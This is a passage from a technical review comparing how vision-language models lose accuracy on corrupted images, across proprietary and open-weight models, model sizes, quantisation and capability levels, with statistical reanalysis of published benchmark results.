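Gemini 3.1 Pro remains the most accurate of these five models under noise, but its lead over Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus shrinks from about 10 points to three. Gemini 3.5 Flash is more accurate than both models in the bottom rows without noise, but less accurate than either with it. It also loses more accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the newer version is less robust here.

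These results do not transfer directly to models that see only a picture and a question, because speech or a transcript can supply what the noisy picture no longer shows. The proprietary group also covers only one developer, and the "open-API" label means the other group isn't limited to open-weight models.

Claude, Anthropic's model family, appears in few of these comparisons. Rehman and Shafique found that Claude Opus 4.7 was competitive on several sets of clean images but degraded most on a set of school chemistry questions, far more than the open-weight InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It remained relatively competitive on the same questions in a second series of tests, which they call traversal perturbations. Both perturbation results come from one school subject, which is a narrow basis for judging the model.

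The ICML version of VLM-RobustBench includes GPT-5.4-mini, but its abstract gives no separate score for the model. The paper reports a largest drop of up to 34 points, the same as before GPT-5.4-mini was added. If that figure covers all 15 models, GPT-5.4-mini lost at most about 34 points under any corruption, no more than the worst open-weight model. The figure doesn't show how it compares with the other open-weight models.

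*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) includes the newest models. It covers 27 open-weight models and six proprietary ones: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and the older GPT-5-mini from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic; and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google. Kim and Moon tested four kinds of task, including reading text and finding small details in large pictures. They reduced the image resolution in steps, down to 1/32 of the original width and height, and also applied blur, JPEG compression, occlusion and noise at five levels each.

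The study tested whether models can predict how much their own performance will drop, so its findings bear only indirectly on whether proprietary models are more robust. Its baseline predicted each model's drop from the average drop of the other open-weight models. This baseline was more accurate than nearly every model's prediction about itself, and the proprietary models' self-predictions were no more accurate than the baseline overall. That suggests that much of the drop is common to both groups, though it does not rule out a moderate proprietary advantage.

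The difference was clearer in counting, where the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed far above that of other models as the number of objects in a picture grew. Those pictures were crowded rather than corrupted, so the result shows an advantage in a hard visual task but gives little evidence about damaged images.

None of the comparisons described here includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so they don't cover the most capable proprietary models. OCR-Robust's detailed results are even less current, since all the proprietary models in its main table are from 2025.

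### What testers can't control in a proprietary service

A tester can hold an open-weight model's parameters and image-preprocessing software constant. A test of a proprietary model measures a whole service, and several parts of that service can affect the result.

A proprietary service may shrink an image before the vision encoder receives it, without telling users. If it halves the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, independent random noise falls to half its strength. The service would then withstand noise better than an open-weight model that reads the full-size image, even if both used the same encoder. Shrinking would also remove fine print, so it could lower accuracy on clean documents.

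Some services let users choose how much image detail the model processes. A low setting may lose small text even in the clean image, so blur has less to remove and the score drops less. Cheng and colleagues do not report this setting for any of their proprietary models. The amount of reasoning can also affect the drop. They report Gemini 3 Flash with and without thinking, but give only one result for each GPT model.

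The measured drop in accuracy can depend on how the tester scores refusals. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean images. With blurred images, it refuses ten and answers 72 of the other 90 correctly. Its accuracy falls to 72% if the tester counts refusals as errors, but stays at 80% if the tester leaves them out.

Some evaluations exclude the cases a model fails to answer, and others count them as wrong. Kang and colleagues exclude refusals, failed requests and unreadable answers from their accuracy figures but count them as wrong in significance tests, and they report both versions where the choice affects a conclusion. *PhoneQC* (2026), a benchmark in which models inspect used phones from photographs, averages scores over only the cases that a model answers. It warns that corrupting an image can change whether a model answers, as well as what evidence is visible.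 Open-weight models can also fail to answer, but a proprietary service may add safety filters or technical failures that testers cannot separate from the model's own behaviour.

A developer can update a proprietary model without changing its name. The MLLM-IC supplement gives specific downloadable versions for its open-weight models, but lists its proprietary ones only as "gpt-4o" and "gemini-2.0-flash", without a date. If an update happens between the clean and corrupted runs, any resulting change in general accuracy looks like a change in robustness. OCR-Robust reports two clean scores for GPT-5.1 that differ by five questions. The difference could come from an update, a different setting or random variation, and the published results don't show which. Running clean and corrupted images in mixed order would spread the effect of an update over both, but a later tester might still be unable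 to repeat the experiment.

Proprietary services also limit what testers can measure. Only two of the six proprietary models in Kim and Moon's study provide probabilities for their answers, and testers need those to check whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

A model's predictions of its own performance are no substitute for testing it. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted that it would do worst at finding small details in high-resolution pictures, but it answered 94% of those questions correctly, one of its best results. Its predictions of how much accuracy it would lose on corrupted images were better than those of most open-weight models, but they were still off by about two points more than an estimate based only on the open-weight models' average drop.

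## Do larger models hold up better than small ones?

When images are corrupted, larger models usually answer more questions correctly than smaller ones from the same family, mostly because they are also more accurate on clean images. The share of its clean-image accuracy that a model keeps under corruption changes little with size, and most published differences in that share are small enough to be due to chance.

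Comparisons within a model family give the best evidence on the effect of size because those models are trained most similarly, but they usually include only two to four models per family.

### The drop per tenfold increase in parameters

Saxena and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of each family:

average drop = a + b × log₁₀(number of parameters)

The slope b is how many percentage points the drop changes when the number of parameters grows tenfold. A negative slope means larger models lose less.

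| Family | Sizes (billion parameters) | Slope on MMBench | Slope on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 4, 8, 14 | −1.44 | −0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4, 8, 30 | −0.38 | +2.95 |
| Molmo2 | 4, 8 | −1.00 | −1.66 |

These slopes are for a tenfold increase in parameters, which no family spans, so they overstate the differences the tests measured. The largest InternVL3.5 model has 3.5 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a slope of −1.44 means a difference of only about 0.8 points between them. Average drops calculated from the published corruption errors and visual gains agree with this. On MMBench, the three models lose about 3.5, 3.3 and 2.7 points, from smallest to largest. On MMMU-Pro they lose 1.4, 2.3 and 0.8 points, so the middle model does worst, and the fitted line explains only 12% of the variation.

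Both Molmo2 lines fit perfectly because each has two data points, and a straight line can always pass through two points. The fit therefore gives no information about where a third, larger Molmo2 model would fall. The slopes come from measured changes of about 0.3 points on MMBench and 0.5 on MMMU-Pro, or two or three questions in each case.

Larger models don't visibly hold up better than smaller ones under upsampling, the most harmful corruption. At the strongest setting on MMBench, the Qwen3-VL models lose 26.3, 30.2 and 29.4 points in order of size, and the InternVL3.5 models lose 30.5, 31.7 and 29.4. The three InternVL3.5 models also lose nearly the same amount under strong pixelation (13.0, 12.7 and 13.2 points). Pixelation leaves the whole scene in view, so cropping can't explain this similarity, as it might for upsampling. Under solarising, however, the loss falls from 14.9 points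 in the smallest model to 11.4 in the largest.

### What counts as size?

The Qwen3-VL slopes depend heavily on Qwen3-VL-30B, which is hard to rank by size. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text or image. Only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time. It needs the most memory of the Qwen models in the comparison but has the fewest active parameters.

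The published slopes match a parameter count of 30 billion. Refitting the lines to the same answers with 3 billion reverses the sign of both slopes, from −0.38 to about +2.0 on MMBench and from +2.95 to about −2.3 on MMMU-Pro. Larger Qwen models would then appear to do worse on MMBench and better on MMMU-Pro.

Neither total nor active parameters are clearly the right measure of the model's size, because they count different things. Leaving the model out doesn't settle whether size helps, either. Of the two remaining Qwen models, the 8-billion-parameter model loses about 0.6 points more than the smaller one on MMBench and 1.0 more on MMMU-Pro, but these differences are only about five and three questions, respectively.

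In a mixture-of-experts model, the location of the experts may matter as well as their number. *OmniMoE-VL* (2026) compares three versions of such a model on clean images and on images degraded by downsampling and blur. With experts only in the language model, the score falls from 81.3 to 77.4, a loss of 4.8%. Adding experts to the connector reduces the loss to 1.4%, and adding them to the vision side as well reduces it to 0.9%. The extra experts also add parameters and raise the clean score, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of their location from the effect of model size.

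Two models in a family may share a vision encoder and differ mainly in their language model, in which case the larger one has no better means of extracting detail from a blurred picture. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-type models and found that larger transformers with the QuickGELU activation function were the most robust overall. Smaller patches and higher input resolution helped only in some domains. A larger encoder might therefore help even if a larger language model does not, but the evidence is indirect because the models tested do not answer questions.

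### Seven model sizes on text-rich images

OCR-Robust covers a wider range of model sizes. The table gives the retention Cheng and colleagues report for InternVL3.5 and the non-thinking Qwen3-VL models. "Charts" includes tables and geometry diagrams.

| Model | Documents, average | Documents, worst case | Charts, average | Charts, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.935 | 0.796 | 0.905 | 0.647 |
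| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.941 | 0.835 | 0.892 | 0.631 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.939 | 0.838 | 0.912 | 0.738 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.933 | 0.794 | 0.941 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.927 | 0.788 | 0.841 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.903 | 0.770 | 0.921 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.954 | 0.826 | 0.928 | 0.640 |

InternVL3.5 has almost exactly the same worst-case retention with 38 billion parameters as with 4 billion. Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger scale does not steadily improve robustness, noting that the 14-billion-parameter model beats the 38-billion one in the worst case on both kinds of material. But the ranking depends on the measure, since the 38-billion-parameter model has higher average retention on charts (0.941 against 0.912).

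The Qwen3-VL results seem to favour larger models a little more. The largest model has the highest retention in all four columns, although the middle one does worse than the smallest on documents.

### Which differences exceed the sampling error?

The published 95% intervals for worst-case retention extend about 0.07 on either side of the estimate for InternVL3.5 on documents, and 0.09 on charts. If the errors of two models are independent, the margin for the difference between them is:

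margin of the difference = √(margin of the first² + margin of the second²)

Two InternVL3.5 models would therefore need to differ by roughly 0.10 on documents or 0.12 on charts to be distinguishable. The 14-billion-parameter model leads the 38-billion one by only 0.044 on documents and 0.088 on charts. Its lead of 0.107 over the 8-billion one on charts is also too small. These comparisons assume that the 14-billion model's error is similar to that of the other InternVL3.5 models, since it has no published interval.

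The same holds for Qwen3-VL. On charts, the largest and smallest models differ by 0.085 in worst-case retention, against a margin of about 0.11. On documents, the widest gap between sizes is 0.056, against a margin of about 0.08. Neither family therefore has a difference between sizes that is clearly larger than chance would produce.

This estimate of the margin may be too wide or too narrow. All models answer the same questions, so part of their sampling error is shared and cancels out in a comparison, which makes the true margin narrower. However, the chart intervals may be too narrow. The interval for Qwen3-VL-8B's clean accuracy on charts is ±3.5 points, but the standard formula gives ±5.4 for 330 independent questions. Comparing two sizes on each resampled set of questions would give a more reliable margin, and Cheng and colleagues could do this with the answers they already have.

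Average retention has a smaller error because it combines 15 conditions, and one difference stands out. On charts, Qwen3-VL-4B keeps 0.841 of its accuracy and Qwen3-VL-32B keeps 0.928, and their intervals do not overlap. The 8-billion-parameter model gets most of that improvement, with average retention of 0.921. If the chart intervals are too narrow, even this difference is borderline.

In VLM-RobustBench, the sampling error of a drop depends on how many answers change. A question that a model answers correctly both times, or wrongly both times, adds nothing to the drop. For one model under one corruption:

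standard error = √[(share turned wrong + share turned right − drop²) ÷ number of questions]

At the highest severity on MMBench, 6.3% of answers change from right to wrong on average, and 1.8% change from wrong to right. With 869 questions, the net change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.95 points, or a 95% margin of about ±1.9 points. On MMMU-Pro, the shares are 4.5% and 2.8%, and the margin is about ±2.9 points if the sample has 324 questions.

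Averaging over 133 settings narrows these margins only partly, because the settings use the same questions and clean run. Calculating the averages' exact error would require the results for each question. The 0.8-point improvement across the InternVL3.5 models on MMBench is only about seven questions. The largest change is in Qwen3-VL on MMMU-Pro, where the smallest model gains 0.5 points on average and the largest loses 2.1. This difference is about eight questions out of 324, too few to rule out chance.

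### Accuracy rises even where retention does not

The next table gives clean accuracy and average accuracy on corrupted images in OCR-Robust, in whole percentages. The figures for corrupted images are clean accuracy multiplied by average retention, and may be slightly too low because retention is capped.

| Model | Documents: clean to corrupted | Charts: clean to corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 52% to 49% | 52% to 47% |
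| InternVL3.5-8B | 57% to 54% | 57% to 51% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 56% to 52% | 55% to 51% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 63% to 59% | 62% to 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 50% to 46% | 50% to 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% to 49% | 49% to 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73% to 69% | 57% to 53% |

The largest InternVL3.5 model scores about ten points higher than the smallest on both corrupted documents and corrupted charts. For Qwen3-VL, the gain is about 23 points on documents and 11 on charts. InternVL3.5-14B does no better than the 8B model, but the differences between the smallest and largest models are well outside the sampling error.

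On corrupted documents, Qwen3-VL-32B leads Qwen3-VL-8B by 20.6 points, mostly because its clean accuracy is higher. If both models kept the same share of their clean accuracy, 0.903, the lead would still be 16.9 points. The other 3.7 points come from the larger model keeping a larger share of its accuracy.

VLM-RobustBench also shows that the model with the smaller drop isn't always more accurate on corrupted images. On MMMU-Pro, the average accuracy of the Qwen3-VL models on corrupted images rises with model size, from 32.0% to 34.7% to 38.6%, but so does the drop. Without the image, the smallest model loses 7.1 points and the largest loses 17.0, so the largest gets more from the images and has more to lose when they are corrupted. On MMBench, InternVL3.5-14B has a smaller drop than InternVL3.5-8B but is less accurate on corrupted images, at about 83.9% against 85.8%, because its accuracy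 on clean images is lower.

Changing the prompt can matter more than a large increase in model size. Qwen3-VL-4B averages about 75% on corrupted documents with step-by-step prompting, while Qwen3-VL-32B averages 69% when it has to answer directly. This shows that some of the apparent benefit of size comes from forcing small models to answer without written reasoning. Cheng and colleagues did not test the larger model with step-by-step prompting, so the result does not show that the smaller model is better with the same prompt.

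### A very small model and a compressed one

Developers who need a model to run on a phone or camera can choose one with fewer parameters or quantise a larger one, which means storing each parameter less precisely, in fewer bits. Erol's blur test used one model of each kind. SmolVLM2-500M has half a billion parameters stored in 16 bits each and needs about 1 gigabyte of graphics memory. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each and needs about 4.5 gigabytes.

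Erol added a 16-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 16-bit Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to help separate the effects of size, precision and architecture. The only corruption was a moderate Gaussian blur, applied to 100 images on which both original models had answered correctly.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Clean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16 | 100% | 97% |
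| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 100% | 97% |

Erol concludes, with reservations about the small sample, that quantisation makes the model more sensitive to blur and that larger models in the Qwen family are less sensitive to it. The image selection undermines the conclusion about quantisation. The 100 images were chosen because the 4-bit model answered them correctly when they were clean, so its score could only stay the same or fall. The 16-bit version had no guarantee of a perfect clean score, so its score could also rise. Both versions score 97% with blur, so the three-point difference in how much their scores change comes entirely from the clean images.

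The size comparison is cleaner in principle because both models are 16-bit Qwen models, but it rests on a net change of four answers for the smaller model and none for the larger. To compare architectures, Erol pairs SmolVLM2 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and calls their sizes comparable, although one has about six times as many parameters.

The sample is too small for any of these comparisons. The 95% interval for a three-point drop runs from zero to seven points. A study would need roughly 750 images per model to have an 80% chance of telling a three-point drop from a six-point one. Choosing only images that both models got right also favours easy images, in which a light blur may remove nothing important.

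Erol argues that the small model fails differently, not just more often. The evidence for this comes from clean images. GPT-4o sorted 100 errors per model from each of two datasets without seeing the pictures, using three main types:

- **Object blindness:** the model misses a prominent object.
- **Semantic drift:** the model names the right kind of object but gets its colour, number or action wrong.
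- **Prior bias:** the model gives an answer that would be plausible for such a scene but is wrong for this picture.

On ordinary visual questions, prior bias accounted for 20.4% of the Qwen model's errors of these three types (11 errors) and 4.2% of SmolVLM2's (three errors). These percentages exclude errors that GPT-4o put in other categories. In captions, object blindness accounted for 46.6% of SmolVLM2's errors and 17.2% of Qwen's. The smaller model may overlook objects more often while the larger one guesses more, but Erol did not classify the errors that blur caused.

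*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) better separates two of these factors, size and precision. It tests Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters in 16 bits, the same model in 4 bits, and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in 4 bits. All three receive the same prompts and images, with six corruptions, including low light, glare and JPEG compression, at three severity levels. Comparing the first two models isolates the effect of precision, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of size. The paper doesn't test the larger model in 16 bits, so it cannot show whether quantisation harms large and small models equally.

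### Small models on camera-trap pictures

Small models matter most where images are poor and there is no reliable connection to a larger model. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4 billion, and BioCLIP, a specialist model with 300 million, on 96 animal species. Every model scored 9.6 to 26.6 points lower on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras than on clean photographs.

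The losses were similar whether the models had to name the exact species or a broader group. The paper infers that the pictures were generally hard to read, and that fine distinctions between species were not the main problem. This supports the earlier finding that fine detail does not always fail first. But the clean and field pictures show different animals, so distance, framing and background may contribute to the loss as well as image quality.

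A small model's own confidence could help a device decide when to pass a picture to a person or a larger model. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small open-weight models under six realistic corruptions. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but the confidence they stated in words did no better than chance. Erol found token probabilities less useful in the 4-bit Qwen model. On clean visual questions, its average token probability was about 0.999 for all 2,000 answers, so a threshold would accept all of them or none, even though only 55.6% were correct.

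## Are more capable models more robust?

Robustness could rise with capability, because a model that understands scenes better can infer more of what a corruption hides. It could also fall, because an accurate model may depend on fine details that corruption destroys first. Or the two could be unrelated, because robustness depends more on the vision encoder, the handling of image size and the training images than on general ability.

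More capable models usually answer more questions correctly when the images are corrupted, but how much their performance drops has no consistent relation to capability. In one benchmark, the direction of the relation depends on how the drop is measured, and in another, the relation changes with the questions used to rank the models.

The comparisons below mostly use clean accuracy to stand for capability, and Spearman's rank correlation to compare it with the loss. The correlation is +1 if two rankings agree exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties:

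rank correlation = 1 − 6 × sum of squared rank differences ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

None of the papers publishes these correlations. They come from applying the formula to the published tables.

### How Bench-C selects its questions

Bench-C, from November 2025, covers the widest range of clean accuracy. Sui and colleagues drew its 4,000 candidate questions from six existing sets, with roughly 200 for each type of task. Three small models (MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B) answered them under 19 corruptions at five severity levels. For each question, corruption and small model, the researchers then measured how much the answer varied across the five levels:

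inconsistency = (1 − sum of squared answer shares) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ number of options)

If a model answering a four-option question picks A at three of the five levels and B at the other two, its answer shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so its inconsistency is (1 − 0.52) ÷ 0.75 = 0.64. A model that picks the same option at all five levels scores 0, even if that option is wrong.

They averaged the inconsistency over the models and corruptions, discarded every question that scored zero, and kept the 849 with above-average totals for inconsistency and varied content. About 30% of the questions come from SEED-Bench-2-Plus, which covers documents, charts and other images that contain text.

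Selecting questions that small models answer inconsistently could itself make accurate models look fragile. A weak model may also answer them inconsistently, and if it is close to guessing on the clean image, corruption can hardly lower its score. A stronger model that reads the clean image correctly starts with a higher score, so its score can fall further.

### The most accurate model loses the most points

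Sui and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with 6 to 16 billion parameters, none of which were used in the selection. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest clean accuracy and the largest drop. Emu3 has the lowest clean accuracy and the second-smallest drop, slightly larger than Falcon2-VLM's. Sui and colleagues conclude that models with higher clean accuracy tend to be more fragile.

The comparison between Qwen2.5-VL and Emu3 reverses when the loss is calculated using only accuracy above chance. In the last row, chance is 25%, assuming four options per question.

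| | Qwen2.5-VL | Emu3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66.7% | 35.2% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 55.2% | 31.1% |
| Drop | 11.5 points | 4.1 points |
| Drop as a share of clean accuracy | 11.5 ÷ 66.7 = 17.2% | 4.1 ÷ 35.2 = 11.6% |
| Drop as a share of accuracy above chance | 11.5 ÷ 41.7 = 27.6% | 4.1 ÷ 10.2 = 40.2% |

Emu3 is only about ten points above chance to begin with, and corruption removes two fifths of that. The same reversal appears across all 13 models:

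| Measure of loss | Correlation with clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drop in points | +0.86 |
| Drop as a share of clean accuracy | +0.55 |
| Drop as a share of accuracy above 25% | −0.45 |

For the drop in points, the squared rank differences add up to 52, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 52 ÷ 2,184 = 0.86. If the two rankings of the 13 models were unrelated, the correlation would fall beyond about ±0.56 only one time in 20. The first result is well outside that range, the second is borderline, and the third could easily be due to chance.

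The 25% chance level is also an assumption. Sui and colleagues do not say how many options the questions have, and their formulas allow any number. They give the option labels as A, B, C, D and "etc", which suggests that some questions have more than four. If every question had five options, the baseline would be 20% and the correlation would be −0.28. With a 15% baseline it would be +0.09. If the models can answer some questions from the text alone, the right baseline is higher than chance, and at 30% the correlation would be −0.53. Bench-C has no run without images, so we cannot tell from the published results which baseline is right.

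They attribute the fragility of accurate models to the finer visual cues these models pick up, which blur destroys, while weaker models rely on coarser features that survive. This may be true, but accurate models would also lose more points if every model lost the same share of what it gained from the image, so we can't distinguish the two explanations by the drop in points.

The pattern is much clearer for accuracy on corrupted images, which has a rank correlation of +0.98 with clean accuracy. Someone choosing among these 13 models for corrupted images would do well to pick by clean accuracy, even though the more accurate models have larger drops.

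### Does the confidence score add anything?

Bench-C's own measure, the Robustness Alignment Score, is based on how corruption changes a model's confidence and calibration. Across all 13 models, the rankings by this score and by drop in accuracy have a correlation of 0.96. Sui and colleagues say the two measures are not highly consistent, and give the example of Falcon2-VLM, which has a smaller drop than mPLUG-Owl3 but a worse score. The order differs for few other pairs of models.

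The two agree because the increase in calibration error determines nearly the whole ranking by score, and that increase depends heavily on answers that change from right to wrong. The score is the negative of the increase, minus two penalties. In the published averages, the penalties total 0.019 to 0.029 for every model, while the increase ranges from 0.036 to 0.109. If a model is 90% confident both before and after corruption, but its answer changes from right to wrong, its calibration error on that question rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

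A model that answers more questions correctly on clean images has more correct answers to lose when the images are corrupted. The loss in score therefore correlates with clean accuracy (+0.79), so this correlation is not independent evidence that capable models are fragile.

The published averages also show that confidence has little to do with accuracy. Gemma 3 and Falcon2-VLM answer 42.8% and 44.1% of the clean questions correctly, but their average uncertainty is 0.079 and 0.507, on a scale where 1 means all options look equally likely.

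The score falls most under blur, elastic warping and strong noise. Brightness changes, fog, frost, snow and JPEG compression lower it less. This order largely matches the one in VLM-RobustBench.

### Equal accuracy, unequal loss

Pairs of models with nearly the same clean accuracy avoid the problem of choosing a measure, because every measure then puts them in the same order. Bench-C has several such pairs:

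- Falcon2-VLM starts at 44.1% and loses 4.0 points, while Eagle-X5 starts at 45.1% and loses 6.9.
- SAIL-VL-1.6 starts at 58.0% and loses 6.3 points, while Idefics3 starts at 56.1% and loses 9.4.

In each pair, one model loses at least about 1.5 times as many points as the other. Parameter counts differ only modestly (7 and 11 billion in the first pair, 8 billion for both models in the second), so neither accuracy nor size explains much of the gap. This is the best evidence in Bench-C that robustness is partly independent of capability.

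Sui and colleagues suggest that Falcon2-VLM benefits from its flexible high-resolution image encoding, which lets it use coarser features when detail is lost. They did not test this by changing the encoder.

Each gap is about 25 questions out of 849. That is probably more than noise, but individual answers are unstable. Under the mildest elastic warping, 66 of Falcon2-VLM's answers changed from right to wrong and 69 from wrong to right, so its accuracy rose only slightly.

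Idefics3 shows a related instability. Under corruption, it scored poorly on questions it had answered correctly from the clean image but improved on those it had got wrong. Sui and colleagues attribute both results to unstable internal representations and do not treat the improvement as real recovery. Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, since a question the model got wrong can only stay wrong or become right.

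### VLM-RobustBench points both ways

Figures from VLM-RobustBench, a March 2026 preprint by Saxena and colleagues, allow the same comparison for nine models. Relative corruption error measures the drop in performance as a share of what a model gains from the image, so it already accounts for answers that come from the text alone.

| Model | MMBench, clean | MMBench, relative error | MMMU-Pro, clean | MMMU-Pro, relative error |
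|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 3.5% | 40.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 5.2% | 35.2% | 4.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 6.5% | 41.0% | 16.5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 3.9% | 31.5% | −6.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 4.4% | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 5.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 7.7% | 37.3% | 11.6% |
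| Gemma 3 12B | 85.3% | 6.4% | 33.0% | 24.2% |

More accurate models tend to lose less accuracy under corruption on MMBench but more on MMMU-Pro. The correlation between clean accuracy and relative error is −0.54 on MMBench and +0.60 on MMMU-Pro. Using the absolute drop in points gives nearly the same correlations (−0.51 and +0.60), so the choice of measure does not explain the difference here.

The models rank differently by clean accuracy on the two question sets, so the results do not necessarily show that capability protects perception and harms reasoning. InternVL3.5-14B, for example, has the highest accuracy on MMMU-Pro but the third-lowest on MMBench. Between the two sets, the rankings by clean accuracy have a correlation of only +0.14, while the rankings by relative error have a correlation of +0.55. The models that lose most on one set therefore tend to lose most on the other, and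 mainly their order by capability changes.

The effect is visible when accuracy on one set is compared with the loss on the other:

| Capability measured by | Loss on MMBench | Loss on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on MMBench | −0.54 | −0.14 |
| Clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro | +0.40 | +0.60 |

Whether more capable models are more robust depends on which benchmark is used to measure capability. If MMMU-Pro accuracy is the better guide to general ability, more capable models are somewhat more fragile on both sets, but if MMBench accuracy is better, they are somewhat more robust on both. Both rankings have weaknesses. All nine models score between 85% and 91% on MMBench, so a few questions can reorder them, and MMMU-Pro accuracy was measured here with a prompt that forbids written reasoning.

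Comparing across sets also removes a source of error. If a model does well on its clean run by chance, its clean accuracy and its drop both rise, which biases the correlation between them upward. This could inflate the +0.60 on MMMU-Pro, but it cannot explain the −0.54 on MMBench.

None of the four correlations is statistically reliable. With nine models, chance produces values beyond about ±0.70 one time in 20, and these nine come from only four families. Removing a single model can also change the correlations considerably. Without Qwen3-VL-30B, the MMBench correlation weakens from −0.54 to −0.35, and without InternVL3.5-8B it strengthens to −0.78. On MMMU-Pro, the correlation rises from +0.60 to +0.81 without Gemma 3. The ICML version, in which Saxena and colleagues test 15 models, may give a firmer answer.

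Mean corruption error correlates much more strongly and consistently with clean accuracy, at about −0.85 on both sets. Saxena and colleagues also note that models with high clean accuracy tend to do well on it. This is close to true by definition, because clean errors count towards the measure.

More capable models seem to be more robust on text-rich images. Among the seven InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models that answered directly in OCR-Robust, the correlation between accuracy on clean images and the share of accuracy lost to corruption is about −0.6 for documents and about −0.5 for charts. Seven models are too few to rule out chance.

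### The claim that robustness and accuracy are "weakly correlated"

In a review of earlier work, Erol writes that robustness and accuracy were weakly correlated in MMRobustBench, which applied 14 visual corruptions to seven benchmarks. This claim seems to support the third answer, independence.

The claim cannot be traced to any data. The reference names T. Li as first author and 2024 as the year, but gives no identifier, and searches for the title find no such paper. Three works with similar names or subjects do not match the description:

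- R-Bench, by Li and colleagues, has the right year and surname, but its first author is Chunyi Li, and it uses 33 corruptions.
- MMCBench, by Zhang and colleagues, has a similar name. It tests whether the outputs of more than 100 models stay consistent, including models that generate images or handle speech.
- *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models Under Distribution Shift* applies 17 image perturbations to 12 models on five tasks, including image captioning and text-to-image generation.

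Erol may have mistaken the title or details of a real paper. Until someone identifies that paper, the sentence is not evidence for independence, and other papers should not repeat the claim as a finding. Erol's own experiments don't test the claim either, since they cover only one blur setting and four models.

Even a correct citation would need to include how the benchmark measured robustness. The same Bench-C answers give correlations from +0.86 to −0.45 depending on the measure, and another measure could easily produce a "weak" one.

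### Training that changes robustness at a fixed size

Comparing existing models doesn't isolate the effect of capability on robustness, because the models also differ in other ways. A better way to test whether robustness is independent of clean accuracy is to change how one model is trained, keep its size the same, and see whether the two change together.

*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes such a change. During training, the method damages some of the image vectors after the connector has converted them for the language model:

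1. It adds random noise to some vectors, mostly from the visually prominent parts of the picture.
2. It replaces a smaller number, mostly from less prominent parts, with a blank marker.
3. The model learns to answer as usual. At the same time, a small extra network must recover the vision encoder's original features from a middle layer of the language model.

The damage and the extra network are used only during training, so the finished model is no larger or slower than before. Training damages the model's internal vectors, never the image files. The tests corrupt the files themselves with noise, blur, weather and digital effects, so any gain in robustness has to carry over from one kind of damage to the other.

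The paper compares each treated model with a baseline that had the same training without the denoising. The table shows averages of the published scores on ten benchmarks. For corrupted images, the scores are also averaged over the four corruption families at the highest severity. The averages leave out MME, an eleventh benchmark, because its scores run into the thousands. The drops are calculated before rounding.

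| | LLaVA-1.5, baseline | LLaVA-1.5, denoising | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, baseline | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 52.5 | 53.4 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| Corrupted score | 46.3 | 48.6 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Drop | 6.1 | 4.7 | 19.9 | 18.8 |
| Retention | 88% | 91% | 74% | 76% |

Accuracy on clean images also rose, by 0.9 points for LLaVA and 1.8 for Qwen, so part of the improvement on corrupted images comes from the models being better overall. But scores on corrupted images rose more, by 2.3 and 3.0 points. The drop caused by corruption shrank in all 40 combinations of benchmark and corruption family for LLaVA, and in 37 of 40 for Qwen.

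The exceptions include Qwen on MMStar. Its clean score rose by 1.2 points and its score under blur by only 0.7, so the drop from blur grew from 19.3 to 19.8 points.

In a few results, clean and corrupted scores moved in opposite directions, which separates capability from robustness more clearly. On MME, which asks yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning, denoising lowered LLaVA's clean score from 1,879 to 1,846 but raised its corrupted scores by 16 to 28. Qwen's clean score fell by about 15, and its corrupted scores rose by 15 to 31. On science questions with images, LLaVA lost 0.3 points on clean images and gained 0.8 to 1.6 on corrupted ones. The changes are small, and a difference of 0.3 points could be chance, but a rise under every corruption family is less likely to be.

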